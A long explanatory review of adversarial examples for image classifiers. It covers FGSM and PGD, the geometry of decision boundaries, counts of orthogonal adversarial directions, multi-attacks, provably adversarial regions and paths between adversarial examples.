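# Are adversarial examples unique? How many a classifier has, what they share, and how known ones yield new ones

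## What is an adversarial example, and what would make one unique?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph a gibbon.

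Adversarial examples existed before the term did. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too small for a person to notice fool deep neural networks too. Most research since then has used image classifiers.

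Whether adversarial examples are isolated accidents or members of large families matters in practice. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) argues that adversarial images are much less worrying if they sit alone or in very thin pockets than if they fill large, compact regions. But "unique" can mean several things here, and adversarial examples are unique in some of these senses and not in others.

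### The terms

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of n pixel values), computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x), …, and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L(x, y) measures how badly those scores fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of n numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. An attack adjusts the input to raise the loss while keeping the classifier's weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

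The perturbation is the change r = x′ − x, where x is the original input and x′ is the adversarial example. The budget ε is the maximum size allowed for r, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55.

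A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer changes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). With more than two classes, the tied scores must also be the highest, a condition that *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) includes in its definition.

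Definitions of a mistake differ, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two. Under the first, the classifier makes a mistake if its answer for the altered input differs from the true label of the original input. Under the second, it makes a mistake if the altered input falls in its error region, the set of inputs it mislabels. The definitions agree as long as the alteration doesn't change the true label, which is why the allowed alteration has to be small.

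Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, uses the same division.

### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

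x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change does very little, but the effects of all n changes add up, so their total effect on the scores can grow with n while the ℓ∞ size stays at ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their maxout neural network then mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits.

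Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step goes outside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack. They started each run from a random point within the budget, which matters for uniqueness.

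### Five things "unique" could mean

- **The smallest perturbation for one input.** Is there a single shortest change that alters the answer?
- **Any perturbation within the budget for that input.** Is there only one that works?
- **The perturbation a given attack returns.** Would a second run, or a different attack, return the same one?
- **One perturbation for all inputs.** Does a single change work on everything?
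- **One set for all models trained on a task.** Do separately trained models have the same adversarial examples?

The first two can be settled exactly for a linear classifier. With two classes, the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b decides the class, and the boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. An input with a positive score lies at distance m = f(x)/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The vector u = −w/‖w‖₂ has length 1 and points from that input straight at the boundary.

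Any perturbation can be written as r = a·u + s, where a is how far it moves towards the boundary and s is movement at right angles to u. The new score is f(x) − a‖w‖₂, which does not depend on s, so r changes the answer exactly when a is at least m (counting a tie as a change).

Now the smallest perturbation is easy to find. The squared length of r is a² + ‖s‖², so the shortest r that works has a = m and no sideways part at all:

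r* = m·u = −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂²

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give this formula. It has one solution, so in this sense the adversarial perturbation is unique.

Within a budget ε, there can be many adversarial examples, because every r with a ≥ m and a² + ‖s‖² ≤ ε² works. The boundary slices a cap off the ball of radius ε around x, and every point of the cap is an adversarial example. If ε is less than m, the cap is empty. If ε equals m, it contains only the point x + r*. If ε exceeds m, it contains infinitely many points, and their perturbations may not be much alike. With m = 1 and ε = 1.25, the sideways part s can be up to √(1.25² − 1²) = 0.75 long. Two perturbations to opposite edges of the cap are then about 74 degrees apart, although the budget is only a quarter larger than the minimum.

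The cap is also a tiny part of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length ε typically has a component of only about ε/55 along any fixed direction, so nearly all random perturbations fall outside the cap until ε is tens of times m. An input can therefore have infinitely many adversarial examples, all in one connected region, that random noise almost never produces.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed perturbations form a cube, and the most damaging one is the corner −ε·sign(w). FGSM computes this corner, so it is exact on a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%.

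### When the boundary is curved

The smallest perturbation is unique less often than the linear case suggests. A classifier with several classes has several boundaries, and an input equally far from the two nearest ones has two smallest perturbations. A curved boundary could produce more, such as when an input at the centre of a spherical region has one in every direction. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that the smallest perturbation "might not be unique" and picked one arbitrarily.

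Nobody can usually check this, because the exact minimum for a deep network is so hard to compute. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason attacks often fix a budget instead. DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, approximates the minimum. It replaces the scores with their linear approximations at the current point, moves to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum. Its perturbations were still about five times shorter on average than those of FGSM, and at least ten times shorter on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Part of that gap comes from comparing ℓ2 lengths, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not.

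Different attacks return different perturbations for the same input. FGSM returns the same one every time, but only because it takes one step from a fixed start. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes the direction of that step as the unique optimum under a first-order approximation of the loss. This is a much weaker claim than saying it is the unique optimum of the loss itself.

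A single attack, PGD, can find many adversarial examples of about equal strength for one image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many local maxima with nearly equal loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the cube of allowed perturbations, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On a two-class linear classifier, every run would have ended in the same corner of the cube because the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the scatter must come from the networks' non-linearity.

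With a linear classifier, one perturbation can work on many inputs but not all. The direction u is the same for every input on one side of the boundary, so a single perturbation of length ε along u changes the answer for all inputs on that side within ε of the boundary. It moves inputs on the other side further from the boundary. Deep networks don't have this limit. *Multi-attacks* (2023) found single perturbations that pushed more than 100 ImageNet-sized images into arbitrarily chosen classes at once.

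Separately trained models share many adversarial examples without having the same set. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, then made perturbations just large enough to fool the first network on every test image. These caused only 5.9% error on the second network, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when they stretched the perturbations from an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The linear picture may explain this rise: two models with slightly different weights have slightly different smallest perturbations, but their caps begin to overlap as the budget grows.

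### From pockets to regions

In the first published account of how adversarial examples are distributed, Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits. To explain why they still turn up next to virtually every test image, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the set is dense, "much like the rational numbers". They wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

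*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates what the analogy would require with a classifier that has to separate positive from negative numbers and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so testing would never reveal an error, yet every number has mislabelled neighbours arbitrarily close by. But nothing explains why training would produce such a rule.

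Every adversarial example x′ strictly past the decision boundary is surrounded by others, because a neural network's scores vary continuously with the input. Szegedy and colleagues themselves computed limits on how fast each layer of one network can change. If the wrong class leads by any margin at x′, it still leads everywhere within some small distance of x′. How far these regions extend remained an open question.

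Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the regions containing adversarial examples extend a long way. Their first reason was that adversarial examples transfer. Networks with different designs and different training data make the same mistakes, which would be surprising if mistakes occurred only at very precise locations. Their second reason was the linear account, on which a perturbation needs only a positive component along the gradient of the loss and enough length, so the perturbations that work again form a cap. They also traced a maxout network's scores for one MNIST digit, a 4, while moving it along the FGSM direction. The wrong answers occurred in long unbroken stretches of the line, "not in fine pockets".

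This view is still consistent with the original observation about random sampling. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable but left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 left none correctly classified. A cap in hundreds of dimensions would produce the same contrast.

The 2014 evidence for broad regions was limited. It followed one line through one image, and part of that line went far beyond any reasonable perturbation budget, into inputs that no longer resembled digits. The claim that the regions were also wide perpendicular to that line was an inference from the linear account, which does not cover everything. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations with a negative component along the gradient at the original image, which is impossible for a two-class linear classifier.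 Later work measured width directly. Tramèr and colleagues found dozens of orthogonal adversarial directions around typical MNIST digits, and Paiton and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the boundary stays close to the input throughout large, continuous subspaces.

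## How many adversarial examples surround one input?

An input with one adversarial example strictly past the decision boundary has infinitely many, so counting them is uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues instead counted orthogonal adversarial directions, which are perturbations at right angles to one another that each fool the classifier within the budget. An input with d values has at most d such directions, so this count is finite. It measures how widely the adversarial examples spread around the input.

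### The formula for orthogonal directions

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input, and suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the classifier's answer changes. Close to the input the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation r raises it by about g·r. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the greatest possible rise is ε‖g‖, which comes from a step straight along g. An attack therefore needs a share

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

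of the greatest possible rise. If α is more than 0 and at most 1, the largest number of orthogonal perturbations that all work is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

There can't be more because the perturbations are at right angles to each other. Dividing each perturbation rᵢ by its length gives a vector of length 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of g's components along these vectors add up to at most ‖g‖². For a perturbation to work, g's component along it must be at least α‖g‖. So if k perturbations work, k·α²‖g‖² is at most ‖g‖², and k is at most 1/α².

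We can reach this number using a k-dimensional cube. The k edges that meet at one corner are orthogonal, and each makes an angle with cosine 1/√k with the long diagonal from that corner. If we rotate the cube until this diagonal lies along g, the edges give k orthogonal directions. Each achieves a share 1/√k of the greatest rise, and this share is at least α.

The lemma and its proof are sound, but Tramèr and colleagues invert α when they apply it, writing ε‖g‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖g‖). They make the same mistake when they describe α in words, which would imply that a larger budget gives fewer directions.

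For the two-class linear classifier of the previous section, α is m/ε, where m is the distance to the boundary, so the number of orthogonal directions is (ε/m)², rounded down. With m = 1 and ε = 1.25, the count is 1, and it rises to 2 only when ε reaches √2. With ε = 5, there are 25 orthogonal directions, each about 78 degrees from the shortest route to the boundary.

### Counts on trained networks

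A deep network's loss isn't linear, so Tramèr and colleagues used the formula only to propose directions. They built k orthogonal perturbations around the gradient and counted how many made the network mislabel the input. They repeated this for several values of γ and kept the best result. The count is a lower bound because the search misses any direction that fools the network but isn't aligned with the gradient.

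On MNIST they used an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found 44.28 directions per digit on average for a small fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable digits. On the linear formula, 200 directions would require a boundary within about 0.35 of the digit. They then tried the same perturbations on a second, deeper network, and 24.87 of them transferred to it. They also tried other search methods, another kind of network and a malware detector:

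| Task and source network | Search method | Directions on the source network | Directions that also fool the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Aligned with the gradient | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Second-order approximation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Aligned with the gradient | 15.18 | 2.24 |
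| Malware detection, fully connected | Disjoint sets of features | 42 | 22 |

The count depends heavily on the search method, so a low count may reflect a weak search rather than a robust network. Convex optimisation, which searches only the zone around the input where the network is exactly linear, found fewer than three directions on average. The second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, found no directions beyond its first.

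The malware result suggests that the spread isn't limited to images. Each program had 1,000 yes-or-no features. Each perturbation flipped up to ten of them, and no two perturbations shared a feature. Flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not check that all the altered programs were still malicious, so some perturbations may have changed the true label.

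### Combinations of the directions

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that each set of directions spans. These fooled the two fully connected networks in 99% and 89% of cases, and the two convolutional networks in 80% and 63%. The 63% seems high, given that only about 15% of the individual convolutional directions transferred to the second network.

The linear picture may explain it. Take k orthogonal perturbations of length ε that each have the same angle to the gradient. Mix them with non-negative weights c₁, …, cₖ whose squares add up to 1, which keeps the length at ε. The component of the mixture along the gradient is then

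ε(c₁ + … + cₖ)/√k

Non-negative weights whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1, so every such mixture is at least as effective as the perturbations it combines. A mixture with equal weights points along the gradient. The orthogonal perturbations are therefore the weakest members of the family, so it makes sense that their mixtures transfer more often.

This fails with negative weights, because reversing a perturbation moves the input away from the boundary. For the linear classifier with 25 directions, a uniform random draw from the whole space they span succeeds only about one time in six. So a 99% success rate suggests that either the draws favoured positive weights or the network also fails in directions where a linear classifier would not.

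Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe the adversarial perturbations as a cone whose dimension varies with the perturbation budget. They point out that "subspace" is the wrong word, because a subspace contains the zero perturbation, which changes nothing.

The same paper extends the count to ℓ∞ budgets and to ImageNet. Since FGSM is optimal for a linear loss, the task is to find orthogonal patterns of +ε and −ε that agree with FGSM's signs as often as possible. The construction uses regular Hadamard matrices, square grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and all have the same sum. For 100 directions, each perturbation moves 55% of the values the way FGSM would and 45% the opposite way, so it keeps a tenth of FGSM's first-order effect on average.

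Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues searched for adversarial directions around 500 images that Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time, classified correctly. They stopped each search at 100 directions and found more than 50 for 30% of the images.

They also tested a version of Inception v3 whose training had included single-step adversarial examples. At budgets of 10/256 and above, the search found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the images, and at least 90 directions for most of the rest. But the search missed perturbations that existed, because it relied on the gradient at the original image, which poorly predicted the loss farther from that image. At a budget of 16/256, a single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% on this network, while the same attack with a small random step first produced 64.8%.

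### Many, but almost impossible to hit at random

Twenty-five orthogonal directions may sound like a lot of adversarial space. But consider the same linear classifier with d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With α = m/ε as before, a random perturbation of length ε crosses the boundary with a probability of approximately

P ≈ (1 − α²)^((d−1)/2) / (α√(2πd))

With m = 1 and ε = 5, this is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Someone testing a billion random perturbations per second would need more than a trillion years, on average, to find one that works.

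Both facts are true of the same input. The number of orthogonal directions depends only on the ratio ε/m, up to a maximum of d, while the probability of a random hit falls exponentially as d grows.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured this contrast on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of these images, limiting their length to a multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length. At least one random perturbation changed the network's answer for only 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the adversarial length, and for 2.57% when it was five times. On ImageNet, even with a limit of ten times, random perturbations changed ResNet50's answer for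 only 2.5% of the images vulnerable to adversarial ones.

The linear calculation predicts the direction of this result but not its size. On CIFAR-10 at ten times the length, it gives 2,000 draws about a 3 in 100,000 chance of finding an adversarial example, but Sutton and colleagues found at least one for about 41% of the images. One possible reason is that real boundaries curve towards the input, so random perturbations reach them sooner than they would reach a flat boundary. Another is that their attack didn't find the shortest perturbation, so the random draws were more than ten times the true minimum. If the true minimum were half the length their attack found, a flat boundary would give 2,000 draws a good chance of success.

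How rarely random noise produces an adversarial example also depends on the gap between the input and the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which that gap shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and the probability that a random perturbation crosses the boundary stays above a fixed constant. So a classifier can look stable under noise because its boundary is a modest distance from the data, even if that distance is far too small to stop an attack.

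### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Random sampling fails because it picks directions without information about the boundary, not because adversarial examples require control over every pixel. Suppose an attacker can use gradients but can search only within a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Such a subspace captures about √(k/d) of the length of any fixed direction, including the direction to the boundary. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the captured share falls below √(k/d) − t with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2).

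On a linear classifier, the best perturbation inside the subspace therefore moves the input about ε√(k/d) towards the boundary. It succeeds if k is at least about d(m/ε)², which is 123 of the 3,072 dimensions in the running example. An attacker confined to 123 random dimensions succeeds about half the time, while a single random perturbation of the same length succeeds with probability 2 × 10⁻²⁹. The 123 dimensions are also linked to the 25 orthogonal directions, since 25 × 123 is approximately 3,072.

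Experiments on deep networks follow the same rule. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD against a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images while allowing it to change only a random subset of the pixel values. Success dropped markedly only when the subset fell below about 10% of the values. For ℓp budgets with p greater than 1, they found that success depends on the budget and the subspace through one quantity,

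ε(k/d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

An attacker left with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget under ℓ2, where the exponent is 1/2, and four times the budget under ℓ∞, where it is 1. A linear model predicts this. Under ℓ∞, each available pixel value contributes its own share of the rise in loss, so losing three quarters of them removes about three quarters of that rise.

These results are for random subspaces, and the choice of subspace matters. If a subspace is orthogonal to the gradient of a linear classifier, no perturbation inside it can fool the classifier, however large it is. Other attacks need to change much less than 10% of the input. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack from 2019 that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of roughly 150,000 in an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

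### One perturbation for 160 images

Orthogonal directions measure the width of the adversarial region, but not how many separate regions there are. In *Multi-attacks*, Stanislav Fort tried to estimate that number from how many images a single perturbation can control at once.

Fort used an ordinary gradient attack with a shared perturbation. He took n images, assigned each a random target class, and adjusted one perturbation P to reduce the altered images' average loss against their targets. The classifier was a ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the images came from CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. After 200 steps, every image reached its target in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some did not. Fort suspects that the optimiser concentrated on the easier ones.

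Fort then used a toy model to estimate the number of regions from n. Suppose N regions surround each image and each region has a random class out of C. A perturbation that moves every image into one of its regions has a 1/C chance of giving any one image its intended class, and a 1/Cⁿ chance of doing so for all n. We can expect at least one success only if N is at least Cⁿ. With C = 1,000 and n = 160, that would be 10⁴⁸⁰ regions around each image. Fort gives only the rough scale, an exponent in the hundreds.

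The toy model's weak point is its assumption that each region around one image provides only one try at getting the desired answers on the others. Two perturbations can land in the same region around the first image and in different regions around the second. For example, suppose a two-class classifier's answer near image i depends only on the sign of the i-th value of the perturbation. Every image then has just two regions around it, yet one perturbation can produce any of the 2ⁿ patterns of answers by setting n signs. The toy model would give an estimate of 2ⁿ regions where there are two. A multi-attack requires the answers on different images to depend on different parts of the perturbation, which is a much weaker condition than having Cⁿ regions around each image.

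Another problem is the size of the perturbations, whose ℓ∞ norms Fort describes as "still pretty large compared to the standard 8/255" even at the highest resolution. Large norms would be expected if a multi-attack is roughly a sum of separate attacks, since the sum of 160 nearly orthogonal perturbations of equal length is about 13 (√160) times as long as each one. Fort's experiments don't test this explanation, but it would account for both the attacks' success and their large norms without requiring an enormous number of regions.

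His experiments on a single image give better evidence that its neighbourhood contains many regions. He found a perturbation P such that adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to a picture of an aeroplane made the classifier assign it to five different classes he had chosen. He also found a two-dimensional slice through the input space where the classifier gave 288 points the classes he had chosen, so that a map of its answers spelled "AGI" and showed the outline of a tortoise.

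But that neighbourhood is larger than the usual perturbation limits. Fort also replaced the different images with 64 noisy copies of one image and looked for a single perturbation that would send each copy to its own target class. The copies behaved like 64 unrelated images only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by then the classifier's probability for the original class had dropped to effectively zero. With much less noise, a single perturbation could not separate them. So the multi-attack results are evidence that the space is divided in a complicated way at large distances, but they are little help in estimating how many regions lie within, say, 8/255 of a photograph.

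### Regions that are adversarial throughout

A proof can replace sampling for small networks. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) developed PARADE in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. The method finds a box in input space, which gives each pixel value its own permitted range, and proves that every point in the box is adversarial.

PARADE begins with many ordinary attacks on one image and fits a box around the successes. This box usually includes some points that the network classifies correctly. A verifier then works through the network layer by layer, bounding the values that each layer can produce for points in the box. If the wrong class still leads in the worst case, every point in the box is proven adversarial. Otherwise PARADE shrinks the box and tries again, choosing which of the box's ranges to cut so that their total width stays as large as possible. Because the bounds are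 loose, the verifier can reject a box that is entirely adversarial, so the true regions may be bigger than the ones PARADE finds.

Dimitrov and colleagues ran this on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five networks. The initial attack had worked on 194 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and they succeeded on 193 of these. On the MNIST networks, the median box contained between 10¹²¹ and 10⁴⁹⁴ adversarial examples. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the medians were 10⁴⁸⁶ and, for an adversarially trained network, 10⁵⁷³. For combinations of changes such as rotation, scaling and shearing, the median regions contained at least 10⁶⁴ to 10⁵⁹⁹ examples, depending on the network and the changes allowed.

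These numbers are proven, unlike Fort's estimate, but they count the images inside one region, whereas Fort tried to count separate regions. Such large numbers are also easy to reach in high dimensions. With 3,072 values per image, about one and a half options per value are enough to give 10⁵⁷³ combinations. The experiment's budget of 0.008 lets each value move about two 8-bit steps in either direction, which allows roughly 10²¹⁰⁰ different 8-bit images. If the 10⁵⁷³ examples are also 8-bit images, the proven region contains less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of the images the attacker may use.

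The results also don't mean that every image has such a region within the budget. Dimitrov and colleagues deliberately chose budgets at which attacks sometimes fail. On the network with the 10⁵⁷³ figure, the attack succeeded on 25 of the 60 correctly classified images.

Random sampling of a region can miss parts where most inputs are not adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions on an MNIST network with an earlier, purely empirical method, and on average 95.5% of random samples from these regions were adversarial. They then sampled the corner of each region closest to the original image, a sub-region a tenth as wide in every dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, and in nine of the corners none were. The 99% that Tramèr and colleagues measured in their spanned spaces also comes from sampling, so those spaces may still contain sizeable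 parts that are not adversarial.

Proofs of this kind were limited to small networks. Dimitrov and colleagues call scale the main obstacle to practical use, because the verifiers they relied on could not handle ImageNet classifiers.

### Do different attacks find different perturbations?

An image can have so many adversarial examples that two attacks on it could easily return different ones. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) tested whether the differences are consistent enough to identify which attack was used.

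They attacked one ResNet50 with FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD, the black-box Square attack, and a patch that changes only a confined part of the image. They ran each of the first four at four budgets, which made 17 combinations including the patch. They kept only successful attacks and trained a second ResNet50 to predict the combination from the perturbation alone. It was right 99.4% of the time on perturbations of images it had not seen, compared with about 6% for uniform random guessing.

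A defender normally sees only the altered image, so Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the perturbation by compressing that image as a JPEG and subtracting the compressed version from it. Accuracy was still 85.05%.

So on this network, each attack returns a characteristic perturbation, usually recognisably different from those of other attacks. Part of this is almost trivial, since FGSM's uniform step size reveals both the method and the budget, and a patch is easy to recognise by its shape. The classifier may therefore be detecting the texture of a perturbation rather than the region of input space it leads to. Two perturbations can look nothing alike and still lead to the same region, as perturbations to opposite edges of a linear classifier's cap do.

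## What lies between two adversarial examples of the same input?

Researchers test whether two perturbations of one image lead to the same region of input space by following a path from one adversarial example to the other and checking the classifier's prediction along the way. If the prediction stays wrong and the path stays within the perturbation budget, every point on the path is another adversarial example.

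With a two-class linear classifier, the straight line is always such a path, because the adversarial examples within the budget form a single cap.

This can fail when there is a third class. Suppose a linear classifier's answer depends on a single coordinate of the input. It picks the true class between −1 and 1, one wrong class below −1, and another above 1. With a budget of 1.25, an input at 0 has two caps of adversarial examples on opposite sides of the ball, and every path between them inside the ball crosses the correctly classified slab in the middle. So we have to measure whether a trained network's adversarial examples are connected.

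### Straight lines between two attacks on one image

Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along segments between the maxima that their PGD restarts reached, which were far apart and nearly at right angles. The loss was highest at the two ends of a segment and dipped in the middle by what they describe as a constant factor, but it stayed well above the loss of a random point. Even a linear classifier can produce such a dip if the two ends move the input towards different wrong classes.

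The dip doesn't show whether the middle of the segment still fools the network. With ten classes, the true class can win only if its probability is at least 1/10, so a cross-entropy loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) guarantees a wrong answer. The answer is guaranteed to be right only when the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.7). Random points usually have a loss near zero, so a loss "well above" theirs could come with either a right or a wrong answer.

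Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, took 25 ImageNet photographs of Egyptian cats, ran PGD twice on each from different random starts, and tested points along the straight line between the two perturbations. The classifier was ViT-Base/16, a standard vision transformer with no adversarial training. Every point they tested fooled it under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 2. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, 97.6% of the points did.

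So on this network, the points between two attacks on the same image are also adversarial, and they are easy to find. But 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence, and all the images came from one class. An adversarially trained network may also behave differently. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss maxima of such networks are much lower, so a proportionally equal dip in loss between two attacks is more likely to restore the correct classification.

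### Class regions are connected but not convex

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) had earlier examined the broader question of whether all the inputs that a network assigns to one class form a single connected region. It tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The algorithm starts with the straight line between two inputs that have the same predicted class. If part of the line leaves the class, the algorithm checks the midpoint. If the midpoint has the wrong label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest perturbation that gives it the desired one. It then repeats the process on the line from each input to the midpoint.

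The algorithm found a nearly straight path between the two images in every pair tested. The tests covered 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary images; an ordinary image and an adversarial example made from an image of another class; and an ordinary image and a perturbed image of random noise.

The regions are not convex, though. A random mixture of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually left it.

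These paths don't settle the question for a single input, because they can go anywhere in input space. A connected region can still have disconnected parts inside a small ball around the input, as a horseshoe does if the ball covers only its two tips. But a path can also remain adversarial while crossing from one wrong class to another, so two adversarial examples of one image may be connected even if they have different wrong labels.

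Confidence drops much further along a straight line when one end is an adversarial example and the other is a real image of the class it imitates. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) attacked images so that a ResNet50 assigned them to the class of a chosen target image, then measured confidence in that class along the straight line from each attacked image to its target. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence was high at both ends and fell to nearly zero in between.

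But this gap isn't inevitable. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed "blind spots", which are images that look like one thing to a person but that the network confidently classifies as another. Their algorithm starts at, for example, a photograph of a goose and moves step by step towards a photograph of a dog. At each step it removes the part of the move along the gradient, which would change the confidence, and adds a small correction to keep the confidence in "goose" high. The result looks like the dog photograph and differs from it by about 0.008 per pixel value (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), with the largest change to any value averaging 0.046. On the straight lines from these images back to the starting photographs, the ResNet50's average confidence was 0.96.

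Here, a blind spot and a targeted adversarial example are both slightly altered dog photographs that the network classifies as geese. The goose classification has no gap along the straight line from the blind spot to a real goose, but it usually has one along the line from the targeted adversarial example. So a gap depends on the particular perturbation that the attack returned, and a different perturbation of the same dog can avoid it.

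### Barriers, and how to get around them

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how high these barriers are. "Mode connectivity" originally referred to the low-loss paths that often join the weights of separately trained networks. Vrabel and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the image instead.

One experiment, using GoogLeNet on ImageNet, compared 5,000 pairs of real images from the same class with 5,000 pairs of a real image and an adversarial example. The highest loss on the straight line between the two images had a median of 1.79 for the real pairs and 5.99 for the pairs with an adversarial example. At those losses, the network gives the class a probability of about 17% and 0.25%, respectively.

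To get around a barrier, Vrabel and colleagues take the point on the line with the highest loss and move it at right angles to the line until its loss is low. They then connect this new point to each end of the original line with a straight line. Between real images, one detour was usually enough to bring the loss below or close to their threshold of 0.001. In their worked example with an adversarial example, an image of a revolver altered so that the classifier labels it a golf ball, new barriers appeared on both halves of the path and required further detours.

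The detours are small. In an example with two real images of jackfruit, the largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the image's maximum pixel value. As Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge, this procedure resembles an adversarial attack on the blocked point, and so does the midpoint step in Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm. If a tiny perturbation can push almost any image into almost any class, it can also push a stray point on a path back into the class it left, which may be much of why class regions look connected.

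The same repair could work between two adversarial examples of one input, because a perturbation at the middle of the segment between them doesn't use the full budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the midpoint of two perpendicular perturbations of length ε is only 0.71ε long. A detour perpendicular to that midpoint perturbation can therefore also be up to 0.71ε long without exceeding the budget.

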